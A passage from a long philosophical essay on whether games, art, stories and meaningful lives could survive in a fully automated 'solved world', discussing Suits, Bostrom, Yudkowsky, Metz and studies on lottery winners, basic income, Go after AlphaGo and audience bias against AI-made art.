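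### Borrowed worth and forgotten rules

A critic could say that games get their worth from serious life. People admire a climber's courage because courage saves lives elsewhere, and children who play shop learn to count change. If nothing serious were left, games might lose that worth.

Some games do seem to be borrowed from useful activities, since running fast once helped people stay alive. But Suits pointed out that hardly anything else in life resembles baseball or golf, and that such games gave people skills nobody had before. Hurka's account doesn't depend on resemblance either, because a climb involves as many steps whether or not anyone has ever needed to climb. The objection is more convincing about applause, since people who had never needed courage might cheer less loudly for a climber, even though she would have done the same thing.

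Another objection is that Suits's utopians would have to deceive themselves. They must try hard to win while knowing that nothing depends on it, and perhaps they could keep this up only by forgetting. Suits seems to have found this idea attractive. In an unpublished myth that Yorke describes, the people of a golden age are so bored that they adopt rules that make things scarce again. Generations later, their descendants have forgotten that anyone chose the rules. They believe they have to struggle, and dream of a world in which they wouldn't. In *The Grasshopper*, Suits suggests that everyone alive may be playing elaborate games without knowing it, and that a carpenter on a roof may be making a move in an ancient game whose rules he has forgotten.

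The forgetful carpenter doesn't fit Suits's definition very well. If he thinks people will get wet unless he finishes the roof, he isn't accepting an unnecessary obstacle for the sake of the activity. He is more like the farmer without a machine. So if utopians had to forget that their struggles were optional, they would no longer be playing games in the sense Suits defended.

Ordinary players don't seem to need the deception. A grandmother can fight for every trick in a card game with her grandson while knowing that it doesn't matter who wins. But playing this way may be harder for a lifetime than for an hour. *31 Laws of Fun* warns that playing one great video game after another does not make a life story, because nothing in one game has consequences in the next. Suits's utopians could play longer games in which events do have lasting consequences. For example, a football club's supporters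 may carry a grudge for sixty years.

Yorke's main objection is that nobody today can know what utopian games would be like, because they would belong to a culture that is still unimaginable. He concludes that nobody has good reason to accept Suits's claim that such games are the ideal of existence. He is probably right about the games people would play after ten thousand years of practice and several redesigns of the brain. But they could still do carpentry and play chess, so the unknown games matter only if people tire of the known ones.

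### Artificial purpose

Bostrom's answer to deep redundancy resembles Suits's. He defines a purpose as something worthwhile that takes sustained effort and draws on several of a person's abilities. If the world no longer supplies purposes, people can create their own, which he calls artificial purpose. Golfers already do this when they decide to get a ball into eighteen holes with an inconvenient stick. Using the stick is part of the goal, because otherwise they could drop the ball in by hand. In utopia, people would likewise have to include in each goal a rule against asking a machine to achieve it.

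Some people will feel that the purposes in games like golf are fake, since nobody needs the ball to be in the hole. Bostrom therefore looks for ways one person could really need another to do something. Astral Codex Ten describes his most contrived example, in which one person, say Anna, pledges to be sad unless another, Ben, climbs Everest. If she can't be sad on her own, she has a machine make her sad. Ben now has a real reason to climb, because he can save Anna from misery, and giving him that purpose is Anna's reason for making the pledge.

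Alexander finds this a little gimmicky, and Bostrom told Greenberg that a simpler version, without the threat of sadness, was "a bit hokey". The trouble is that Anna created the problem so that Ben could solve it. She is like someone who jumps into a canal so that a friend can rescue her. The friend saves a life, but he might reasonably ask her not to do it again. If Ben turns back at the last camp, Anna will be miserable for nothing. It would be kindest for him to talk her out of the pledge at the start.

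The simpler version works better when the wish wasn't created to give someone something to do. For example, a girl wants her father to come to her school play. A robot that looked exactly like him and clapped in all the right places would not fulfill her wish, because she wants him to be there. No machine, however capable, can make him redundant, since his presence is part of the result she wants.

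Bostrom thinks that many traditions work this way. If people built robots to perform their ancestors' rituals, they would not be keeping the rituals going. Greenberg gave the example that a guest who had a machine write their wedding speech would let the couple down, even if the speech was good. Alexander adds that nobody can send a robot to fast for them on Yom Kippur, and that if a dead grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it. He also mentions playing in a World Cup that one's community cares about. Nobody has to threaten to be sad, but the player has much the same reason to try as Anna's pledge gives Ben.

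So deep redundancy could never be total while people cared who did things. How much this leaves them to do is less clear. Attending school plays and remembering grandmothers would not fill three hundred years, and few of these tasks are difficult. They also depend on wishes that people at technological maturity could edit, so the girl's father could in principle have her adjusted to prefer the robot. That would be a monstrous thing to do, which suggests that most people don't regard such wishes as mere obstacles to an easier life. Alexander observes that most people today aren't changing the world either. (Philosophers such as Metz would still ask whether a life needs to do more good than this to be meaningful.)

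### The shortcut in the corner of the eye

One of the thirty-one laws, condensed from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *High Challenge*, is that making a life easier doesn't always improve it, any more than making a video game easier does, and that people should clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges. Yudkowsky argues for this by taking the policy of making games easier to its extreme. If people play a game to collect gold and points, they should welcome a program that gets them past the hard parts, and removing those parts would be simpler still. The perfect game would then be a screen that displays "YOU WIN" forever.

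He doesn't think challenge always comes first. If a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars, she should buy it, because the suffering of even one patient outweighs any fun she might have in the laboratory. But a civilisation that has cured cancer can't go on curing it, so such goals won't last. For the long run he recommends activities that are good to pursue and not just to complete, with real effort, real rivals and a real chance of losing.

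This plan conflicts with a different law. Yudkowsky thinks that offering people a way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even if they always refuse. He imagines a computer game in which the player can always see a corridor that leads past all the enemies to the end of the level and contains all the treasure she could have won by fighting. Even if she never used the corridor, she would know during every fight that she didn't need to be fighting.

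In a fully controlled universe, every challenge would have an easy way around it. Suits's definition makes this problem worse, because it requires a game to have an easier way that the players reject. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that people call an extraordinarily efficient way of doing something an invention in the real world, and cheating in a game.

Yet climbers aren't tormented by the option of taking a helicopter. Alexander says that everyone knows it would be cheating to fly to the top, and that climbers can feel proud only if they get there the old-fashioned way. But a climber decides against the helicopter at home, and by the time she is exhausted and frightened she can't easily change her mind. The corridor is different because it stays open at the worst moments. If a climber could reach the summit at any time by saying a word, she would have to refuse with every step, even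 when her feet were frozen.

A few anecdotes from players support this, though they are weak evidence. One of Yudkowsky's readers plays the fantasy game *Skyrim* on a hard setting because it is more satisfying overall, but feels tempted to lower the difficulty after every tough battle. Another said that players of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* can get around almost every obstacle by crawling through ventilation shafts, and that this undermined the rest of the game even for people who didn't use them.

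People who want a challenge can resist a shortcut by making it harder to take. Yachts in the Vendée Globe, a solo race round the world, carry engines, but the organisers seal the propeller shaft. A becalmed sailor could still use the engine, but the broken seal would show it. Players in a fully controlled universe could ask a machine to refuse them help until the end of a match, or for a year. Bostrom briefly suggests whole zones without rescue. Such arrangements work only if people can bind themselves in advance and the machines keep refusing when they change their minds. Somebody would have to think carefully beforehand about emergencies, such as a climber falling into a crevasse.

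### Chess and Go after the machines

People already play games that machines play better. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997, and programs that run on a phone have long been stronger than any human player. People still play chess, and the website Chess.com reported 100 million registered members in December 2022. That figure doesn't measure how the machines affected the game's appeal, because many of the accounts are surely idle, and the pandemic and a television drama about a chess prodigy brought in a lot of players. But it does show that people can know a machine plays much better than they do and still want to play.

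Professional chess players have had more to adjust to, because they prepare their openings with computers. In the 2018 world championship match, all twelve regular games were drawn. In response, some professionals have played more of a variant that Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996. The pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements, too many for anyone to memorise the computer's recommended moves for all of them.

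In Go, machines overtook people more suddenly. The program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one in March 2016. A 2023 study by Shin, Kim and colleagues, *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, covered more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a strong program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. They found that human play improved markedly after machines became superhuman, and that players made more moves nobody had made before. Some of the improvement must come from memorising the programs' moves, but the players evidently still thought getting better was worth the effort.

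Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. He had other reasons to be unhappy with professional Go, including a long dispute with the Korean players' association. If his stated reason was the main one, he had valued being at the top, and he lost that when AI surpassed human players. His games against people were no easier than before, so on Hurka's account his wins would have been as much of an achievement. An amateur who has never been near the top loses much less, which may be why so many people kept playing.

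All this is weak evidence about deep redundancy. Chess shows that people will play a game that machines play better, but those people still have to do many other things themselves. Professionals still earn prize money, and players who want to improve still have to study, because nobody can have Lee's skill written into their brain overnight. Most players also have jobs and families that need them.

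### Lottery winners and unconditional income

Studies of people who receive money without working for it test something closer to shallow redundancy. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared Swedish lottery players who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' earnings fell immediately and stayed lower, but only by about 1% of the prize per year, so someone who won a million kronor earned roughly 10,000 kronor a year less.

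A 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman found that lottery winners in Illinois were not much happier than 22 of their neighbours, and took less pleasure in ordinary things such as eating breakfast. But the study included only 22 winners, and the researchers had no record of how they felt before winning. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed thousands of Swedish lottery players between five and twenty-two years after a draw. Those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect did not appear to fade, although the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller.

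Experiments with unconditional income have also found modest changes in how much people work. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month (*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, 2024). The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second, and spent most of the extra time on leisure. In Finland, the government paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 whether or not they found a job. In the second year, they worked about six days more than unemployed people outside the experiment, though a change in the rules for other claimants that year makes the comparison less reliable. In a German trial that reported in 2025, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years and went on working about forty hours a week, much as the comparison group did.

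These results count against the idea that people stop functioning as soon as they have some unearned money. They are weaker evidence of what people would do if they never needed to work. Most of the prizes were too small to retire on, and everyone in the experiments knew when the payments would stop, so quitting a job would have been reckless. The participants also lived among people who worked, as Keynes's idle rich did, and their own efforts still had results. A nurse in the German trial who kept her job had patients who needed her care. If she wanted to get fit or learn Italian, the €1,200 could pay for a gym or a teacher, but she would have had to do the training or studying herself.

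## What art would be for

Suits's utopians build houses by hand because they enjoy carpentry, but he did not expect them to write plays. He thought that art takes its subjects from what people do and feel, including their ambitions, moral dilemmas and griefs, none of which could exist in Utopia (*The Grasshopper*, quoted in Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia*).

Suits' claim that utopians would have no art fits badly with the rest of his book. People who devote their lives to games want to win, and many will lose. A runner who trains for forty years and always comes second knows frustration, and she faces a moral dilemma if she gets a chance to sabotage her rival's shoes before a race. *Playing with Art in Suits' Utopia* (2019) offers a different argument for art in utopia. Playing some games involves artistic engagement, and utopians would have no good reason to avoid those games. A contest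 in which each player has to cap the previous player's verse would presumably qualify. That is enough to refute Suits' claim, but the verses might still not be about anything that mattered.

### Huxley's Controller

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), Mustapha Mond, the World Controller for Western Europe, explains to a young man raised on a reservation why nobody may read *Othello*. He says the state bans old things, especially beautiful ones, because it wants people to like new things. He adds that people would not understand the play anyway, and that nobody could write a new one like it, because tragedy requires social instability. Mond agrees that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films whose audience can feel the actors kissing, but he thinks a society has to choose between happiness and high art.

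In *Brave New World*, Helmholtz Watson, who writes for the state, gloomily admits that his work is idiotic because he has nothing to say. When Mond, the World Controller, exiles him, Helmholtz asks for an island with a thoroughly bad climate because he thinks wind and storms would help him write. He accepts the Falklands.

Mond blames stability, but he has done much more to his people than make them safe. The citizens of *Brave New World* have no parents, spouses or lovers to feel strongly about. The state has conditioned them to behave, and they take a drug if anything goes wrong. A playwright would struggle to write much about such people even during a war. The builders of a fully controlled universe could remove dangers and leave people's attachments alone. Helmholtz is some evidence that safety need not silence a writer. Earlier in the novel, he writes verses about being alone without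 the help of a storm, and gets into trouble for reading them to his students.

Economists have looked for evidence that unhappiness helps artists. In *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?* (2017), Karol Jan Borowiecki analysed about 1,400 letters by Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt, and found that they composed more after their letters turned sadder. In *Death, Bereavement, and Creativity* (2018), Kathryn Graddy and Carl Lieberman studied 33 French and 15 American artists. Paintings from the year after a friend or relative died tended to sell for less than the same artists' other work, and were less likely to end up in a major museum. Neither result shows that contented people make bad art. The first study covers only three composers, and the second concerns deep grief, which may stop people working in a way that ordinary sadness does not.

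### Fukuyama's museum

In *The End of History?*, Fukuyama (1989) argued that liberal democracy had won the contest between ideologies. He ended by predicting that the period after history would have "neither art nor philosophy", only a museum of human history to look after. Margaret Thatcher's adviser Charles Powell sent her the essay with a note saying that Fukuyama was being rather facetious about the centuries of boredom ahead, and that this part wasn't essential to the argument.

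Fukuyama says that the ideological struggle called forth daring, courage, imagination and idealism. He seems to assume that art depends on these qualities, but he gives no separate argument about art.

He took the idea of an end of history from Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s and later worked as an official of the European Economic Community. In a footnote to his published lectures, Kojève originally wrote that war, revolution and philosophy would disappear but that people could keep art, love and play indefinitely. He then had second thoughts, and in the second edition of 1968 he added to the footnote that if human beings became contented animals, they would put up buildings as birds build nests, and give concerts like frogs and cicadas. *Back to the end of history* takes this addition as its main text.

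Kojève changed his mind again after visiting Japan in 1959. He thought the Japanese had lived for nearly three centuries without civil or foreign wars and had spent them perfecting Noh theatre, the tea ceremony and flower arranging, all for the sake of form. He called this snobbery and meant it as a compliment, because he thought it set humans apart from animals. *'Round Dusk* similarly treats his end of history as an opportunity for poses and play.

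Japan's long peace is a fair test of Fukuyama's prediction, and it contradicts him, since the period produced Bashō's haiku, kabuki and Hokusai's prints. But it does not answer Suits, because people still had private sorrows. In one of the period's best-loved haiku, Kobayashi Issa grants that the world is only dew, and adds, "and yet". He wrote it after his small daughter died of smallpox, which would not have killed her in a fully controlled universe.

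### What *Othello* needs

Art shows people conflict, consoles them and lets them share thoughts and feelings. It also lets artists explore form and display skill, and gives audiences something beautiful. For each of these functions, full control could remove the need for it, remove the material it depends on, or leave both intact.

*Othello* is mainly about conflict. Othello, a general in the service of Venice, promotes another man over Iago. Iago uses a stolen handkerchief to persuade Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello smothers her and kills himself. In a fully controlled universe, something would stop him from killing her, but almost everything before the murder could still happen. A woman could marry a man her father dislikes, a colleague could resent a promotion, and a husband could believe a liar instead of his wife.

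Dramatists could still write about murder even if control had put an end to it. Shakespeare took the plot of *Othello* from an Italian story by Cinthio, and as far as anyone knows he never went to Venice. Most people who have wept at the play have never commanded an army or killed anybody. Writers draw on current events, but they also draw on the past and on imagination, which control would not take away.

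The audience does need to know what jealousy is like. If people had edited jealousy out of themselves, they might watch Othello as though it had nothing to do with them, so Mond has a point about understanding. But that would result from altering their minds, which people could decline to do. At technological maturity, someone without jealousy might even be able to feel it temporarily while watching the play.

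*Othello* is powerful today partly because audiences know that jealous husbands really do kill their wives. People who knew that this could never happen again might find the last act a little like fantasy. In Sophocles' *Antigone*, a king forbids a woman to bury her brother. Few people in the audience now have to fear that, but they still care because they know what it is to be torn between family and authority. *Othello* would probably survive as well, with some of its urgency gone, and most wives would accept that loss in exchange for an end to such murders.

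Control would remove much of the need for consolation, though not quickly. A woman of three hundred may have buried her parents before anyone could save them, and she may go on wanting requiems for centuries. People would still fall in love with someone who didn't love them back, and friends might still choose to die. Some art would lose its use as the need shrank, but only because people were suffering less.

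### What a cello suite needs

The piece the woman practises in the morning might be the first of Bach's six suites for solo cello, from around 1720. Nobody knows what occasion he wrote them for, if there was one. Its prelude has no words, characters or plot. For nearly all of its 42 bars, the cellist plays a steady stream of quick notes, mostly one at a time. The notes leap between low and high, so a listener hears a bass line and a tune above it. Towards the end, an open string sounds repeatedly while the other notes move around it, and the listener waits for the home chord, which arrives in the last bar.

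Bach creates and resolves tension with notes, so nothing has to go wrong in the world for his music to work. People in a fully controlled universe would still have both the need and the material to explore form. Suits could reply that the ending of a piece satisfies people only because they have wanted things and had to wait for them. He may be right, but people in such a universe would still wait for things, such as the end of a close match or a friend's return from a long journey.

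Some listeners look for real grief behind Bach's music. His first wife died in 1720 while he was away with his employer, and one musicologist has argued that the Chaconne for solo violin is a memorial to her. There is little evidence for this, and most people who love the Chaconne have never heard of her.

The suite also gives the cellist something difficult to do and her listeners something beautiful to hear. People would still need both. Control threatens the display of skill only because technological maturity brings shortcuts, and those shortcuts threaten every other difficult activity too. Her listeners would have plenty of beauty without her, because machines could supply it.

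Art's remaining purpose would be contact between minds. In *What Is Art?*, Tolstoy asked what could justify the labour, the lives and even the goodness that people sacrificed for art. He answered that art lets a person who has had a feeling infect others with it through words, sounds or movements. A fully controlled universe would remove the sacrifices, but people would still need to share feelings, since even those who have known each other for a century can misunderstand one another.

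Complete control might also offer a faster way to share a mood. If the cellist could copy hers directly into a friend's brain, she would not need Bach to convey it. But the philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought, in *The Principles of Art* (1938), that artists do not know exactly what they feel until they have expressed it. If he was right, copying her mood before she had worked it out would only give her friend the same confusion. This is more convincing about a poem that took a month than about plain high spirits, which a copy could presumably convey well enough.

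### Whether stories need pain

Control seems to threaten stories more than music, because writers are taught to make trouble for their characters. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky collects advice from writers' manuals, including that every scene must end in disaster. As a child he couldn't write fiction, because he wanted things to go well for his characters. Yudkowsky considers an argument he had long resisted, that even a good life needs a little pain. The reasoning is that a world in which nothing goes wrong contains no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about.

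He replies that a good story and a good life have to meet different standards. Assassins can make a story exciting, but most readers' lives don't seem emptier without them. Fifty years of happy marriage can be wonderful to live through even if there is little to tell about them.

But he doesn't think this settles it. He has noticed that some successful novelists stop hurting their characters as they get older, and that a story in which everything keeps going right is excruciating to read. He wonders whether such a life would be excruciating to live. Stories may need only striving, in which case nobody has to suffer. Or the great stories may be tragedies because of how human beings are built. An unskilled torturer can cause pain in seconds that is more intense than any pleasure a skilled lover can give in hours. Writers have to exaggerate every feeling to convey it on a page, and perhaps they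 can't make happiness intense enough. A civilisation able to redesign its brains could correct that.

Yudkowsky also questions Orwell's suggestion that people can imagine happiness only by contrast. He notes that some people are born unable to feel pain, and he has never heard that they find too little pleasure as unbearable as others find pain. This is weak evidence, because such people can still compare their happiness with loneliness and disappointment.

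He leans towards what he calls the path of courage, in which people would get rid of the pain that destroys a mind, make themselves stronger, and keep pains like burnt fingers and broken hearts. Writers could set stories in that world, and its inhabitants could understand ours. He admits he may just be afraid of a bigger change. Children who grew up there might go on to abolish heartbreak, and *Romeo and Juliet* would then seem a relic. He says he doesn't know whether there is any point in delaying that step.

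One of his readers thought that ending hatred between groups would alone make *Romeo and Juliet* feel dated. Another recalled Orson Scott Card's *The Worthing Saga*, in which a few people with godlike powers protect everyone from pain, then stop because they decide that such a world has no stories. People who were hurt after that might reasonably ask who benefited from the stories.

Jane Austen's *Emma* is a good precedent for the idea that striving is enough. Austen introduces her heroine as handsome, clever and rich, a woman who has had very little to vex her. In one of the book's most painful moments, Emma makes fun of Miss Bates at a picnic for talking too much. Mr Knightley tells Emma afterwards that the joke is worse because Miss Bates is poor. Nobody in a solved world would be poor, but people could still talk too much, know it, and be hurt when someone laughed. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws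 of Fun* similarly advises writers that life will not become boringly easy for their characters as long as the characters can make things difficult for each other.

### A story set in a solved world

Alexander sets Bostrom a more demanding test in his Astral Codex Ten review. Someone should be able to write a story about people in a solved world whose lives an outsider would recognise as happy and meaningful, so a gripping plot would not be enough. He expects the story would include sports, communities and ritual, but finds it very hard to imagine how the parts of a world without limitations would interact.

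P. G. Wodehouse's stories about Bertie Wooster pass half of the test, because most readers would call Bertie happy but few would call his life meaningful. Bertie has money, good health and a servant far cleverer than he is, and Wodehouse wrote about him for nearly sixty years.

Iain M. Banks came closer in his novels about the Culture, a society in which benevolent machines called Minds run everything and nobody has to work. In *Look to Windward* (2000), a composer named Ziller asks the Mind that runs his artificial world whether it could write music as good as his. It could, so Ziller asks why he should bother composing. The Mind compares him to a climber who struggles up a mountain and finds picnickers at the top who flew there.

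The novel still depends on suffering, though. Ziller's new symphony marks the night when light arrives from stars destroyed in a war eight hundred years earlier, and the plot follows an outsider sent to avenge a more recent war. Banks shows that readers can care about people in a nearly solved world, but most of the danger in his story comes from outside that world.

A quieter story might not need to borrow its stakes from elsewhere. Chekhov wrote stories with less at stake than the choice the cellist now faces. Her friend, who is singing to twenty people this evening, sent her his songs last week, and she thinks they are poor. A machine could improve them in seconds, but he asked her instead. If she says nothing, he may find out from the faces in the room. If she tells him, he may cancel, and he hasn't sung in public for sixty years.

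It is harder to say how much the test would prove. A talented writer could make a dull life sound attractive. A failed story would not prove much either, since readers would judge it by the standards of their own world, where meaning mostly comes from being needed.

### Better audiences

Bostrom's first suggestion for people who reject wireheading, as Alexander reports it, is that they spend their time appreciating art. They could alter their minds to have the refinement of a great critic such as Harold Bloom and spend eternity on the great books. They could also become beings able to appreciate works as far beyond present humanity as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. Plenty of scholars already live for appreciation, and nobody thinks their lives are meaningless. (Whether the possible works would ever run out is the same problem as for other new experiences.)

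Whether a woman would still need to read Shakespeare depends on what the engineers would add. If they gave her Bloom's opinions, she would know that Falstaff is one of Shakespeare's greatest creations without having read or watched the plays, but if they gave her his memory and ear for language, she would still have to read them.

*How Much Are Games Like Art?* (Hurka, 2022) describes Nguyen's view that judging a work of art is in important ways like playing a game. People want to reach the right judgement, but they want to reach it themselves, so an expert's list of correct opinions would spoil the activity, just as filling in someone's crossword would. Better abilities would let them judge art at a higher level, but ready-made opinions would leave them nothing to work out.

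Refinement could also leave the woman with less company. If she could hear every flaw in her friend's songs, she might find an evening of them hard to sit through. She could turn off her refined hearing when she arrived, but she would remember what she had thought of the songs that morning. The problem would be smaller if her friend improved along with her, because he might then write better songs.

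### Making what a machine makes better

Improving the audience doesn't give the artist a reason to make art. If the only purpose of songs were to give people something beautiful to hear, machines should write them. A songwriter could still write for the challenge, but chess would give him that too. Tolstoy gives a reason particular to art, that the audience may want to hear from someone. This reason holds only if audiences care who made a work, which psychologists have tested by changing the label on the same work.

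In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-made pictures and told them at random that each was by a human or by an AI. People rated the pictures they were told were by a human higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Since an AI had made all the pictures, the difference must have come from the label.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2025) did the same with creative writing. Across 16 experiments with about 27,000 people, readers rated a text roughly 6% lower when they thought an AI had written it. Several attempts to reduce this penalty had little success. Readers seemed to rate the texts lower largely because they found them less authentic.

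*Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) measured how authorship labels affect readers' preferences. In the study, 556 people compared passages from Raymond Queneau's French classic *Exercises in Style*, which tells the same trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 different ways, with imitations by the language model GPT-4. Some readers saw no labels, some saw the correct ones, and some saw them swapped. The labels shifted preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whichever passage was labelled as human, a small effect by the usual conventions (Cohen's h = 0.28). Thirteen AI models given the same choices showed a shift of 34.3 points, so the bias does not have to come from a wish for human company.

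The results for music are more mixed. In *AI composer bias*, Shank, Stefanik and colleagues (2023) told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed what they were hearing. Listeners liked classical music less if they thought it was by an AI, but the label made no difference to how much they liked electronic music. Perhaps people already expect electronic music to come from machines. If so, the bias could fade wherever machine-made work becomes normal.

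These preferences are small compared with differences in quality. If readers would rate a machine's story 10% higher than a person's without labels, a 6% penalty would still leave the machine's story about 3% ahead. Readers have already favored machine writing in some comparisons of this kind. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked 1,634 people to tell poems by ten established poets from imitations by ChatGPT. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems lower when told that an AI had written them, but overall they rated the AI's poems higher than the poets'.

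Most of those readers were not experts, and they may have preferred the imitations because they were easier to follow. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) therefore included experts, who were not told which passages were written by AI. They strongly preferred passages by trained writers to those from ordinary chatbots. But when the researchers trained a model on one author's complete works, the experts preferred its imitations of that author to the trained writers' attempts. The passages were at most 450 words long, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model or a trained writer would write the better novel.

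People also infer more from a label than who made the work. In 2023, a reader who saw "made by AI" might have assumed that a work was low-quality, derivative or likely to take income from an artist. In a solved world, nobody would need an income from art and everyone would know that the machines made good work, so part of the penalty for AI-labelled work could disappear.

Some of the preference for human work may also be admiration for effort. Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, found that people rated a poem higher if they thought the poet had spent eighteen hours on it rather than four. A singer who had his skill written into his brain would lose his advantage over machines if the preference is about effort, but would keep it if people want to hear from another mind. Bellaiche and colleagues found signs of both, since the effect of their labels on how much people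 liked a picture and how beautiful they found it varied with how much effort and how much of a story they saw in it.

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were judging strangers, usually for a few minutes and for a small payment. The singer's audience may have known him for a century. Parents keep a child's drawing on the fridge for years without thinking it is good, and they wouldn't want to swap it for a better one. The experiments are probably a poor guide to how much it would matter to those twenty people that the songs were his. They are more useful for predicting what would happen if he tried to fill a stadium, where the machines would be a much greater threat to him.

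## Meaning, self-direction and places left uncontrolled

The cellist could find nearly every one of her hundred thousand days enjoyable and fulfilling, play well and have good friends, and a critic could still deny that her life meant very much. In his own summary in Morioka's (2015) *Reconsidering Meaning in Life*, Thaddeus Metz treats happiness and meaning as separate goods, so a person can have plenty of one and little of the other. He thought, for example, that a bored Mother Teresa would have lived a significant life. Metz's (2011) *The good, the true, and the beautiful* describes meaning, roughly, as whatever deserves great pride or admiration, or is most worth striving for apart from one's own pleasure.

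### What redundancy would take away

Metz asks what Mother Teresa, Mandela, Darwin and Dostoyevsky have in common, and rejects several simple answers. Absorption isn't enough, since people can be absorbed in a soap opera. Close attention to something real isn't enough either, since someone could study a navel. Creativity leaves out Mother Teresa, because changing bedpans as she did was not very original.

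He proposes that great meaning comes from using one's reason in a positive way towards the conditions that account for much of the rest of human life. Mandela protected people's power to make their own decisions, which shapes most of what they go on to do. Darwin explained where species come from, and Dostoyevsky wrote about guilt and death. Trimming people's toenails also helps them, but little else in their lives depends on it. (A condition must explain other things and not just be necessary for them. Nobody would be here if an asteroid had wiped out humanity, but knowing that doesn't make anyone an Einstein.)

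*Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* quotes a fuller version from his 2013 book. In this version, opposing whatever threatens these conditions also counts toward meaning, degrading sacrifices don't, and the bad parts of a life should lead to better ones in a way that makes a compelling story. Metz cites the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a man relives one day until he has filled it with good deeds. Metz thinks the man's life would be less meaningful if he repeated that excellent day until he died than if he moved on.

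Most of these routes seem unavailable in a fully controlled universe. Nobody needs liberating or nursing, and machines have probably made the important discoveries. Hammerton reports that Bostrom accepts that such lives would lack a crucial ingredient on Metz's theory, because people whose effort is entirely redundant can't orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value.

But "produces" could mean either causing a result or making a difference to whether it happens. Suppose a man pulls a toddler out of a swimming pool, unaware that a rescue machine was two seconds behind him. He saved her, even though she would have lived anyway, and most people would admire him for it. Metz himself denies that great meaning depends only on long-term results. So the man's act could still be meaningful despite being redundant.

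The problem arises the following summer, once he knows about the machine, which is faster than he is and never drops anyone. If he pushes past it to reach the next child first, he puts her at risk for the sake of his own meaning. According to Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Bostrom sees the same problem for parents. If a machine nanny were better for a child, even in having the right flaws, every hour of what he calls "D.I.Y. parenting" would do some harm. A girl who already loves her father would lose something no nanny could replace, but a newborn has no such preference yet, so someone would have to decide whom she will come to love.

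### Loving what is good

Bostrom questions whether a meaningful life has to produce anything. A virtuous person can orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating what is already there, and a solved world would give her better opportunities to do so than ours.

Metz may disagree with this less than it seems. In 2011 he listed producing, protecting, revealing and respecting as examples of a positive orientation, and his later summary adds appreciation. Someone who only appreciated things would still fit poorly on a list that includes Mandela. But Metz was explaining great meaning, the kind found in the lives of Nobel Prize winners, and he left ordinary lives for later work. A woman who loves her friends and understands why Bach is good may have an ordinary amount of meaning in her life, as most people do now.

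Appreciation might also come too easily. Engineers could give a woman a love of Bach overnight. If she then heard what was good in the music, her appreciation would be as accurate as anyone's, though few people would admire her for it. That matters if meaning requires something to be proud of, as Metz thinks, but not if it requires only the right relation to something good.

Bostrom's own theory is "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose". Roughly, a purpose gives a person's life meaning if it takes in most of her life and she has strong reason, from outside her everyday concerns, to adopt it. A nun's devotion to God would be a clear case if God exists. Hammerton says the theory combines familiar elements in a somewhat original way, and that it doesn't require a person to produce good. Someone could qualify by loving the good, provided that this love organised her life.

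Religion would be the most obvious source of such purposes, but Alexander doubts that it would survive. In his Astral Codex Ten review, he imagines that people become clever enough to work out which religion, if any, is true. If none is, that source of purpose is gone. If one is, and everyone knows exactly what each act of worship achieves, going to church might be no more meaningful than doing one's taxes. But being certain that one's mother exists doesn't make visiting her less meaningful. Alexander also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. They could still give thanks, which is already a large part of prayer.

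Bostrom shows that one plausible theory allows meaningful lives in utopia, but Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend the theory systematically against its rivals or weigh the lost meaning against the extra happiness.

A small calculation shows how much depends on the weighing. Suppose a nurse today has 6 units of meaning and 4 of happiness, and her counterpart in a solved world has 2 of meaning and 9 of happiness. Let *w* be the number of units of happiness that one unit of meaning is worth:

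nurse today = 6w + 4

counterpart = 2w + 9

The two lives are equally good when *w* is 1.25. The nurse has the better life if *w* is higher, and her counterpart does if it is lower. The units are invented, but any comparison of this kind needs a value for *w*, and nobody has defended one. Metz says that happiness and meaning each contribute independently to making a life worth choosing, which fits adding them together but doesn't give a value for *w*. Perhaps no sum is right, because no amount of pleasure might be enough to make up for a complete lack of meaning.

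### The experience machine

A person could also love things that aren't there. Robert Nozick's experience machine, which Hurka used in his defence of achievement, first appeared in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as an argument against hedonism. If pleasure were all that mattered, nobody would have a reason to refuse a lifetime in a machine that gave them whatever experiences they liked best.

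Nozick thought people would refuse to enter the machine for three reasons. They want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine would also limit them to a reality that people had made.

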